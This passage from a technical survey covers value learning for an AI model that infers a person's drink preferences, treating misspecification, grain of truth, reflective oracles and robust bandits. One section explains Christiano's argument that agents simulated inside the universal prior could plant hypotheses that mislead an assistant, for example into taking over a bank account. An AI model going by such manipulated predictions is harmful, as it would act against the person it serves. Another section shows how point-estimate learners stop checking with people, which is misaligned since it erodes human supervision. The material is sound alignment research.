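If the agent's prior has missing probability, its utility function must also cover histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter describe two interpretations of the missing probability. In one, it is a chance of death, and the agent keeps only the rewards it has already received. In the other, it represents ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the worst continuation.

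The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the history before the reward arrives. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always playing safe is worth 1. If the ending is interpreted as death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it is interpreted as ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The prior does not determine which interpretation is correct. A prior made only of measures does not require this choice.

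A computable utility function also makes learning possible in principle. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) considers an agent that knows its objective but not how its actions affect the world. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can return to the start at any time. The paper proves that for any computable objective, some algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of computation steps depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

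The proof reduces the infinite problem to a finite one. Because the objective is computable, a program can find a horizon $H$ after which nothing changes the score by more than a chosen amount. (If no such horizon existed, the program that computes the score to that precision would have to read arbitrarily long histories. Since each step has finitely many possibilities, some infinite history would then keep it reading forever.) The algorithm treats every history of up to $H$ steps as a separate state, gives a reward only at the end, and applies an existing method for problems of fixed length.

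With ten states, four actions and a horizon of 66 steps, there are about $10^{106}$ such histories. Yang and colleagues chose not to require polynomial time, so their theorem doesn't provide a bounded learner. The theorem also assumes a known objective, which a value learner would first have to infer. Computability is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of learning, though the same researchers had earlier proved that some objectives about the infinite future, stated in temporal logic, are not learnable in this sense.

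### Could agents inside simple programs skew the prior?

The universal prior covers every program, including programs that simulate whole universes. In 2016, Christiano argued that some of these programs could make the prior dangerous to rely on. A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. They might realise that someone elsewhere makes important decisions using the universal prior, and try to influence those decisions. They would write a string of symbols in some conspicuous place in their universe. The string would match the decision-maker's observations up to a critical moment and then continue in whatever way suited the beings. A program that simulates their universe and prints the string is one of the hypotheses in the prior.

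Such a hypothesis might correctly predict someone's choices of drink for years. It then predicts that the person would enthusiastically agree to the assistant taking over their bank account when the assistant considers doing so. No earlier evidence counts against this hypothesis, because until then it made the same predictions as the true one.

The influence of the beings' hypothesis depends on its length. An honest hypothesis might have to describe the laws of our universe and then specify where in it to find this person's answers. Suppose the laws of either universe take 500 bits, and finding the answers takes another 300. If the beings' hypothesis takes 250 bits beyond the laws to specify the conspicuous place and the string's target, it starts with $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

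Solomonoff's bound limits the total error, so the beings could not mislead the assistant forever. But for an honest hypothesis of 800 bits, the bound allows about 277 completely wrong predictions, which could come at any time, and a single one might be enough for the beings to achieve their aim.

The main dispute is whether the beings could choose their target using so few bits. They would have to decide whose observations to imitate, and if there were a trillion equally good targets, the choice would take about 40 bits. Christiano thought they would have an advantage because they could concentrate on the observations behind important decisions, while the honest hypothesis has to specify an ordinary place in the physical world. However, the beings would need enough computing power to work out what the decision-maker sees. Groups with different goals might also push the predictions in different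 directions, or they might agree on a compromise.

Nobody has proved or refuted the argument, because it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write. It also applies most directly to an ideal learner with the universal prior. If a learner considers only simple models of a tea drinker, none of those models is complex enough to contain a civilisation.

A time penalty makes hypotheses that simulate a universe less likely. If life takes $10^{60}$ steps of simulation to appear, the speed prior of Filan and colleagues reduces the weight of such a hypothesis by about 199 bits. The honest hypothesis gets a similar penalty if it also simulates a universe from the beginning. The penalty therefore helps only if there is a faster way to predict the person, such as a direct model of how they choose, that takes fewer than about 199 extra bits to describe. An accurate model of a person could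 easily take more.

The type of penalty also matters. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses a related hope that a speed prior would favour a program that reports what a model already represents over one that works out what a human would believe. It includes the objection that this depends on exactly what the prior penalises, which might be circuit depth, for example. Circuit depth measures how long a computation takes when as many steps as possible run in parallel, so a penalty on it would grow with the age of a simulated universe but hardly with its size.

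A strict limit on running time would exclude simulated universes, but it would also exclude any true hypothesis that takes too long to run. If someone thinks about a decision for a week, an accurate model of their reasoning may exceed the limit, and the learner would have to rely on a model of someone who decides in a hurry.

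## What happens when the person fits none of the learner's hypotheses?

A bounded learner can't represent someone whose choices take too long to simulate, and it must also divide its computing power among its hypotheses. If it has 1,000 hypotheses about the person, each can use only a thousandth of that power on average, so the person may well compute more than any of them.

The person may also be predicting the assistant. If they have noticed that it stocks whatever they ask for most often, they might ask for coffee today, although they want tea, so that the coffee doesn't run out before their guests arrive. To model that request, the assistant needs a model of how the person models the assistant, which includes the assistant's model of the person. Kosoy and Pathak mention that realizability fails for this reason when two agents run similar programs or when one agent can predict the other's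 actions. The truth normally lies outside the hypothesis class of a bounded learner that lives with a person.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists have studied mutual prediction since the 1990s. Suppose two players repeatedly play a known game. Neither knows the other's strategy, but each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$, puts a prior on $H$, and plays the best response to what they expect the other to do. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player is using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if both priors contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

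The best response to a mixture of all the strategies in a class is often more complicated than any of them. For example, if $H$ contains every strategy that needs at most a second per move, computing the best response to a mixture of them may take far longer than a second. The assistant's own strategy is then outside $H$. If the person reasons the same way, their strategy is also outside $H$, and each player has ruled out the other's actual strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large and natural class that contains the best responses to mixtures of its own strategies.

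Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any mixture of its members. In each round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to a mixture of these strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first, which is also a strategy in the class. Adding the strategy "copy the other player's last move" breaks this property.

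### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation has to start another. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle.

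A reflective oracle avoids an apparent paradox because it may answer at random when the probability it is asked about is exactly $p$. Suppose $T$ asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where $p$ is one half and random answers are allowed. This strategy can defeat any computable predictor, but with a reflective oracle it only makes $T$'s output a fair coin toss.

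Leike and colleagues took as their class all the policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. It contains every computable policy, and also the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. Ties between actions, which stop AIXI from being anytime computable, cause no trouble here. To choose between tea and coffee, with values $V$ between 0 and 1, an agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

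$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{tea})-V(\text{coffee})+1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If the two drinks are equally good the answer may be random, but then either choice is optimal.

They also proved that some reflective oracle is anytime computable. Their program assigns approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps to check that the answers are consistent, and then moves on to $k+1$. When it can't extend its answers consistently, it changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually converges.

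A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the players must also learn the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever while the second always plays heads. Both could do better, but neither will experiment if each has a prior under which any departure from this routine very likely leads to zero reward forever. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, they converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

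Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where Bayesian players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. They also explain how the result fits with John Nachbar's theorem that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. The reflective class lacks one of these properties because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic substitute in the class.

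None of this gives the assistant a usable algorithm. The strategies are only anytime computable, and the theorems don't limit how many rounds the players need. All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Kosoy and Pathak still count the problem as open. Even a practical solution would leave most of value learning unsolved, because the theorems are about players who already receive their own rewards.

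### The closest wrong hypothesis

If the truth is outside the class, ordinary learning methods don't stop or report an error. They settle on whichever hypothesis predicts the data best. Suppose the person says "tea" in a fraction $p$ of a long run of answers, and a hypothesis gives "tea" probability $q$. The average log-likelihood per answer is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q) = -\mathcal H(p)-D(p\,\|\,q)$$

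where $\mathcal H(p)$ is the entropy of the answers, which is the same for every hypothesis, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the KL divergence from the truth to the hypothesis. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Bayes' rule also ends up there. After $n$ answers, the odds between hypotheses $q_1$ and $q_2$ have changed by a factor of about $e^{n(D(p\|q_2)-D(p\|q_1))}$, so the closest hypothesis soon has nearly all the weight, however bad it is.

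The closest hypothesis can have the person's preferences backwards. For example, a person might value tea 1 unit more than coffee and choose tea 73 per cent of the time when they think about it. In 60 per cent of cases they don't think, and pick whichever drink the question names first. The assistant names coffee first in 80 per cent of its questions.

| First drink in the question | Share of questions | Chance of "tea" |
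|---|---|---|
| Tea | 20% | $0.6+0.4\times0.731=0.892$ |
| Coffee | 80% | $0.4\times0.731=0.292$ |
| Either | 100% | 0.412 |

If the assistant uses the Bradley–Terry model and ignores the order, its estimate of the gap converges to $\log(0.412/0.588)$, or about −0.35, so it concludes that the person prefers coffee. After 100 answers the standard error is about 0.20, so some doubt remains. After 10,000 answers it is 0.02, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.31, far from the true value of 1. An assistant that considers only two candidate gaps, 1 and −1, becomes certain even faster. A typical 100 answers contain 41 for tea and 59 for coffee, which gives odds of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million to 1, in favour of −1, the wrong candidate.

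A check on overall accuracy would miss the problem, because the fitted model predicts "tea" 41 per cent of the time, as often as the person says it. The problem is visible in the table, where the person says "tea" 89 per cent of the time when it comes first and 29 per cent when it comes second. A learner that models the order can recover both the habit and the true gap from those two figures. If the assistant only alternates the order, its estimate becomes 0.37, which has the right sign but is much too small. Both remedies require someone to have suspected that order matters.

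In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that had a correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted walker goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

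### How much can a small error distort the reward?

The model in the tea example is badly wrong. Whether a nearly correct model would give a nearly correct reward function depends on how one measures the error in each.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how much milk to pour. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom maximum likelihood infers the wrong reward. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues construct this person by altering the probabilities only at the exact actions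 in the data. A very narrow spike in probability at 31.7 millilitres hardly changes someone's overall habits, but it has a large effect on the likelihood if the learner happened to see them pour exactly that amount. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem is more encouraging. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. If the log-likelihood is curved enough everywhere, with curvature of at least $c$, then

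$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)$$

where the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person meets.

With unlimited answers, the curvature makes the model's average log loss at $\theta^*$ exceed its minimum, at $\tilde\theta$, by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. No prediction can have a lower average loss than the true probabilities, so this excess is at most the divergence between the person and the model.

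In the tea example, the divergence is 0.22. If the assistant considers gaps between −2 and 2, the curvature is at least 0.105, so the squared error is at most 4.3 and the error at most 2.1. The actual error is 1.35. The bound guarantees the right sign for a gap of 1 only if the divergence is below about 0.05. A better model of the person improves the guarantee slowly, because halving the limit on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

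Hong and colleagues also tested several simulated biases in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, and demonstrations from real people. They found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. However, they also give a simple navigation problem where the curvature condition fails.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. A gap of 0.01 in favour of tea and a gap of 0.01 in favour of coffee are very close in that sense, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate first remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping. They then rescale what is left to length 1, giving $s(R)$, and define

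$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\big\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\big\|$$

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the two standardised rewards is 60 degrees.

Almost no guarantee holds under this measure. Skalse and Abate proved that if a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward, as Boltzmann-rational behaviour does, then an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can move the inferred reward by nearly the maximum distance. For example, a person with a gap of 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with a gap of −0.01 chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the ranking. Someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing if the assistant picks the wrong drink, but the distance does not reflect this because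 of the rescaling.

Small errors in the discount rate can do more harm. Suppose a person is indifferent to kitchens and has a discount rate of 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits their behaviour gives 450 for entering the kitchen and −500 for leaving it. At a discount rate of 0.9, a quick visit is worth $450-0.9\times500=0$, so these rewards count as harmless potential shaping under the learner's assumption. At the person's real rate, the visit is worth −5, and an assistant that plans with that rate will avoid the kitchen. Skalse and Abate proved that for any error in the discount rate, however small, the distance can be as large as 0.5.

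The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. If it thinks a drinks machine gives tea 51 per cent of the time when the true figure is 50, it may explain a button worth 1.5 by assigning values of 99.5 to tea and −100.5 to coffee. Under the true probabilities, those values make the button worth −0.5. Skalse extends this result to every policy derivable from the values of actions under optimal play. A wrong $\beta$, however, does no harm by this measure because it only rescales the reward.

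These are worst cases, and both examples need enormous rewards that nearly cancel. A learner that preferred small rewards would not choose such rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might help, but the restricted class must still contain the person's true reward function, so this remedy again assumes realizability for rewards.

### Agnostic learning

An alternative to making the model accurate is to seek a guarantee that holds even when the model is wrong. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the environment and requires only that the learner do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class.

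This works well for small classes. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Some algorithms have regret against the best of $N$ policies that grows as $\sqrt{NT}$ over $T$ rounds, even if an adversary sets the rewards. That guarantee is useful for three drinks, but for the $2^{50}$ arrangements of 50 household settings, the bound is lower than $T$ only after about $10^{15}$ rounds.

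Kosoy and Pathak report that, for many natural problems of learning from labelled examples, agnostic learning is computationally intractable even though the realizable version is easy. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic version usually also needs an impractical amount of data.

Value learning has a further difficulty, because an agnostic guarantee has to refer to something the learner can observe, which for the assistant is the person's answers. Its estimate of −0.35 predicts those answers as well as any gap in its class could, so it satisfies an agnostic guarantee for prediction, but the assistant still serves the wrong drink.

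### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another approach still assumes that some hypothesis is true but lets each hypothesis describe the world only in part. Each hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The learner assumes that the true distribution is somewhere in the set and does not assign probabilities to the set's members.

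For example, the assistant might assume that the person answers by the Bradley–Terry model at least 40 per cent of the time, and leave open what they do otherwise. If $\sigma$ is the chance that they choose tea when they follow the model, the overall chance of "tea" can be anything from $0.4\sigma$ to $0.4\sigma+0.6$. The observed figure of 41 per cent fits every $\sigma$, so the assistant learns nothing about the gap, but it doesn't become confident in the wrong answer.

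If the assistant separates the questions by which drink comes first, it learns much more. To fit the 89 per cent for questions that begin with tea, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.73, and to fit the 29 per cent for the others, it must be at most 0.73. The assistant therefore finds the true gap of 1, although it never assumed that the person favours the first drink. It gets an exact answer only because the person's habit is as strong as the hypothesis allows. A weaker habit would leave a range of possible gaps, and a stronger one would put the person outside the class again.

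To act on a credal set, an agent can judge each action by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesian learning, a broader theory that Kosoy helped to develop, builds on this rule. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains, its beliefs consist of pairs $(m,b)$, where $m$ plays the part of a probability distribution and $b$ is an added constant. The agent values a policy with utility $U$ at

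$$\min_{(m,b)}\big(\mathbb{E}_m[U]+b\big)$$

The constant can record the value at stake in events the agent has since ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied credal sets to bandits, and Kosoy and Pathak asked in October 2026 when a program can solve the resulting problem efficiently. They call it the robust bandit problem. It has a set of arms $X$, a set of outcomes $D$, a known reward $r(x,y)$ for each arm and outcome, and a class $H$ of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from $H$ and keeps it secret. In each round:

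1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ in $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from $P_t$ and receives $r(x_t,y_t)$.

The value of an arm is its expected reward in the worst case that the true hypothesis allows, and $V^*$ is the value of the best arm:

$$V^*=\max_{x}\,\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(x,y)]$$

The regret after $T$ rounds is

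$$R_T = T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

Suppose that tea pleases the person on 60 to 90 per cent of days and coffee on 50 to 100 per cent, depending on moods that nobody can predict. With a reward of 1 for each day the person is pleased, tea has a worst-case value of 0.6 and coffee 0.5, so $V^*$ is 0.6. An assistant that always serves tea has no robust regret, even if coffee would have pleased the person every day. An agnostic learner would have to compete with always serving coffee. Robust regret is a weaker standard, which is why it is achievable for much larger classes.

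Kosoy and Pathak's main result covers a linear version. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is $r(x,y)=a^\top x+b^\top y$. Each hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy

$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

and leaves everything else open. For example, an arm could be a recipe, and an outcome could record how much the person enjoyed the drink and how well they slept. A hypothesis might fix the sum of the two for each recipe and leave the adversary to divide it between them. The possible average outcomes then form a line across a disc. A further condition, with a cutoff $S$ between 0 and 1, stops this line from merely grazing the edge of the disc.

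### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner doesn't need to know $B$, $C$ and $d$ exactly. It combines each arm $x$ and outcome $y$ into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$. If $y$ is a possible average outcome for $x$, then $w$ lies in a flat subspace determined by the true hypothesis. The learner needs to learn enough about this subspace to choose good arms, and it can ignore any direction that the adversary never uses.

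Because outcomes are noisy, a single observation can't establish a new direction. The learner therefore represents its knowledge by an ellipsoid, the set of vectors with $w^\top V^{-1}w\le 1$ for some matrix $V$, and stretches it as evidence comes in. A simple version of the algorithm plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise the arm has done about as well as the learner expected, and the block adds little regret. This version's regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

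The better version doesn't wait for a fixed number of rounds. It gives each arm the score

$$\min_{y\in D}\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,w^\top V^{-1}w\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt T$. The penalty is large for vectors unlike any that the learner has seen. An arm that the learner knows little about therefore gets a high score, and the learner tries it. The learner then does the following:

1. It plays the arm with the highest score, updating the average vector $\bar w$ after every round.
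2. It ends the block after $n$ rounds, as soon as $n\,\bar w^\top V^{-1}\bar w$ reaches 1.
3. It adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^\top$ to $V$ and chooses again.

A surprising arm ends its block early, while an arm that behaves as expected can continue for a long time. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, which can't grow very large, so the number of blocks is only of order $\log T$. A block of $n$ rounds costs at most about $\lambda+n/\lambda$. Adding these costs gives

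$$\lambda\log T+\frac{T}{\lambda}$$

which is about $\sqrt T$ when $\lambda=\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than such factors, because an ordinary linear bandit is a special case and already has regret of that order. Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves, and the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$ from their notes.

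Finding the arm with the highest score involves a minimum inside a maximum. Convex duality, a standard optimisation technique, simplifies this by turning the inner minimum into another maximum. The result is a single problem with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock had already found a polynomial-time method for problems with a fixed number of such constraints.

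A polynomial regret bound still allows slow learning. The bound is $\sqrt T$ times a factor that depends on the dimensions and on $S$. With 50 dimensions each for arms and outcomes, $S=\tfrac12$ and $b$ of length 1, that factor is about 45,000 even without constants and logarithms. The bound on average regret would then fall below 1 per round only after two billion rounds, though the algorithm may do better than its bound.

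### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard. A polynomial-time learner for any of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If the learner used randomness, so would the method. In the table, a simplex is a set of lists of non-negative numbers, where the numbers in each list add up to 1. One such list could be the shares of a week that someone gives to each drink.

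| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints on the average outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret about $\sqrt T$ |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret about $\sqrt T$ |
| Cube | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The cube is the natural model of a household with 50 dimmer switches, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Its corners are the $2^{50}$ arrangements with every switch at one end or the other. Kosoy and Pathak show that a hypothesis can make an arm's value rise with

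$$\sum_{\{i,j\}}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

where the sum covers any chosen set of pairs of switches. The best arm is then a corner that sets as many of those pairs as possible to opposite ends. Finding it is the same as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a well-known NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT.

In this example, choosing the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard, because someone with a fast learner could find the best arm by running the learner against a simulated adversary and using the arms it settles on. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, learning is hard even though finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy.

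Bandits are also far simpler than people. In a robust bandit, the learner already knows how good every outcome is, which a value learner has to find out. The credal set for each arm never changes, so what the assistant serves today can't change the person's tastes or habits tomorrow. The guarantee still requires the true hypothesis to be in the class, so it doesn't cover a person who violates even the loose constraints of every hypothesis. Alexander Appel and Kosoy have extended the regret bounds to some problems where actions have lasting effects, but without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step.

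## How much computation and communication does value learning take?

A learner may be guaranteed to learn what a person wants eventually and still need more computation, or more answers, than anyone could supply. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require an efficient learner to run in polynomial time and keep its regret below $p(n)\,T^{1-\alpha}$. Requiring only that the average regret shrink to zero would leave a loophole, which Leonard Pitt pointed out in 1989.

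### Postponing the hard work

Pitt's delaying trick postpones a computation of $2^n$ steps until about $2^n$ rounds have passed. Until then the learner serves any drink. In each round it restarts the computation on the same early answers and stops when the round's time runs out. The time allowed per round grows with the data, so eventually the computation can finish. Every round takes polynomial time, and the average regret still falls to zero because $2^n$ is fixed for any one household.

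Requiring a rate rules this out. With 50 household settings and a loss of 1 per round, the learner has a regret of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, when the computation finishes. If $\alpha$ is one half and $p(n)$ is $n^2$, the regret limit at that point is $2{,}500\times2^{25}$, or about $8\times10^{10}$. With a larger polynomial, regret would still exceed the limit, but only in households with more settings.

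Regret accounts for the delay because it increases with every bad drink. If the learner only has to identify the truth eventually, delay isn't penalized. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) describes a broad class of learning criteria that a learner can still meet after postponing its conclusions. Under these criteria, each step can be fast while the total time has no limit.

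Ryo Yoshinaka thought that three requirements together would block the trick. Each hypothesis must fit all the data so far, the learner must keep a hypothesis until the data contradict it, and it must propose only hypotheses it can learn. Case and Kötzing (2009), in *Difficulties in Forcing Fairness of Polynomial Time Inductive Inference*, proved that these requirements do not restrict the trick at all in one setting and block only some versions of it in two others. A survey by Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka (2016), *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm*, still lists how best to build efficiency into this kind of learning as an open problem.

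### Why exact Bayesian updating is hard

Suppose the person either likes or dislikes each of 50 things, such as milk, sugar and lemon. They accept a tray if at least one of its features suits them, and the absence of something can be a feature. If they accept a tray with milk, lemon and no sugar, then they like milk, like lemon or dislike sugar. After 200 accepted trays, the posterior covers every set of likes and dislikes that fits all 200 answers. Finding even one such set among the $2^{50}$ possibilities is an instance of 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

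A program that could compute the posterior could also find such a person. It would compute the probability that the person likes milk, assume they do if this is at least one half and that they don't otherwise, update on that assumption, and move on to sugar. After 50 updates it would have a complete description that fits every answer. The method works even if each computed probability is wrong by almost one half, since an estimate of at least one half guarantees the true probability is above zero. So even crudely approximating the posterior is NP-hard in the worst case.

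Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which record which variables depend directly on which others. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adds that it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem like 3-SAT, and that the difficulty depends on the network's structure. If every tray involved only three neighbouring items in a fixed list of 50, a program could work along the list with 48 small tables of eight entries each. Networks that a program can break up this way have low treewidth. According to *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023), inference is also manageable when no conditional probability is extreme, because a randomised algorithm can then find approximate answers. The Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards also avoids the search for a best fit, because its log-likelihood is concave.

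Approximation can still be useful despite worst-case results. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) compares this to fluid mechanics, where engineers often cannot solve the equations exactly but get good results from approximate methods. It also says that a single method is unlikely to be best for every problem.

### What the approximations give up

The approximation that takes the least computation keeps only the best single estimate of the person's utility function, which removes the learner's reason to check with the person. Suppose a new tea is worth either 2.2 or −1.8 to the person, with equal probability, and they judge it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Serving it without asking is worth 0.2 on average. Letting them decide is worth $0.5\times0.9\times2.2-0.5\times0.1\times1.8=0.9$. An assistant that keeps only the average treats the tea as worth 0.2,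 so it values asking at $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ and serves the tea without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that when the person is boundedly rational, a machine must model its uncertainty about their utility to be sure of remaining under their supervision.

Variational methods keep a whole distribution but restrict it to a simple form, for example by treating a person's tastes as independent of one another. If the answers show that the person likes exactly one of milk and lemon, each with equal probability, no independent distribution can represent this. The usual fitting rule, which gives no weight to anything the true posterior excludes, would put all the probability on one of the two possibilities.

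Sampling methods track a limited number of hypotheses. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) presents a method that simulates several possible planners and extends each planner's plan only when a new action arrives. Sampling methods typically approach the true posterior as the number of samples grows, but a fixed number doesn't guarantee a close approximation. If one person in a million has a certain goal, 1,000 samples from the prior will include it about 0.1 per cent of the time.

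A learner can improve its chances of finding a person's goal by proposing hypotheses that fit what it has seen. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a word-spelling task in which 9 to 11 lettered blocks could spell between 150 and 800 English words. Its method samples likely completions of the letters already in place, much as someone who sees a kettle boil might guess that tea is next. This saves a lot of computation when people have common goals, but the learner may never consider an uncommon one, such as boiling water to loosen a jar lid.

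### Agreement as a communication problem

Even with unlimited computing power, the assistant and the person have to exchange information. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much they must exchange. The framework has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective $j$ is a function $f_j$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states of the world. The agents start with different information, exchange messages about what they expect, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

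For example, suppose the state is whether the milk is fresh and whether the person is tired, with all four combinations equally likely. Milky tea is worth 1 if the milk is fresh and the person is tired, 0.5 if the milk is fresh and the person is rested, and 0 if the milk is sour. The assistant has seen that the milk is fresh, so it expects 0.75. The person knows that they are tired, so they expect 0.5. When the assistant reports 0.75, the person can infer that the milk is fresh, so they now expect 1. When they report 1, the assistant can infer that they are tired, so it also expects 1.

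In general the agents need only agree approximately. After their messages, every pair of agents $i$ and $k$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\Big(\big|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\big|\le\varepsilon\Big)>1-\delta$$

for every objective, where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is agent $i$'s expectation given everything it has learned.

In the milk example, both sides start with the same prior. Scott Aaronson showed that two such agents need about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Nayebi drops the assumption of a common prior, since an assistant and a person may start with quite different beliefs. The prior distance $\nu$ adds up the differences between the probabilities two agents give to each state. If the only question is whether the milk is fresh, and the person's prior that it is fresh is 0.9 while the assistant's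 is 0.5, $\nu$ is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$.

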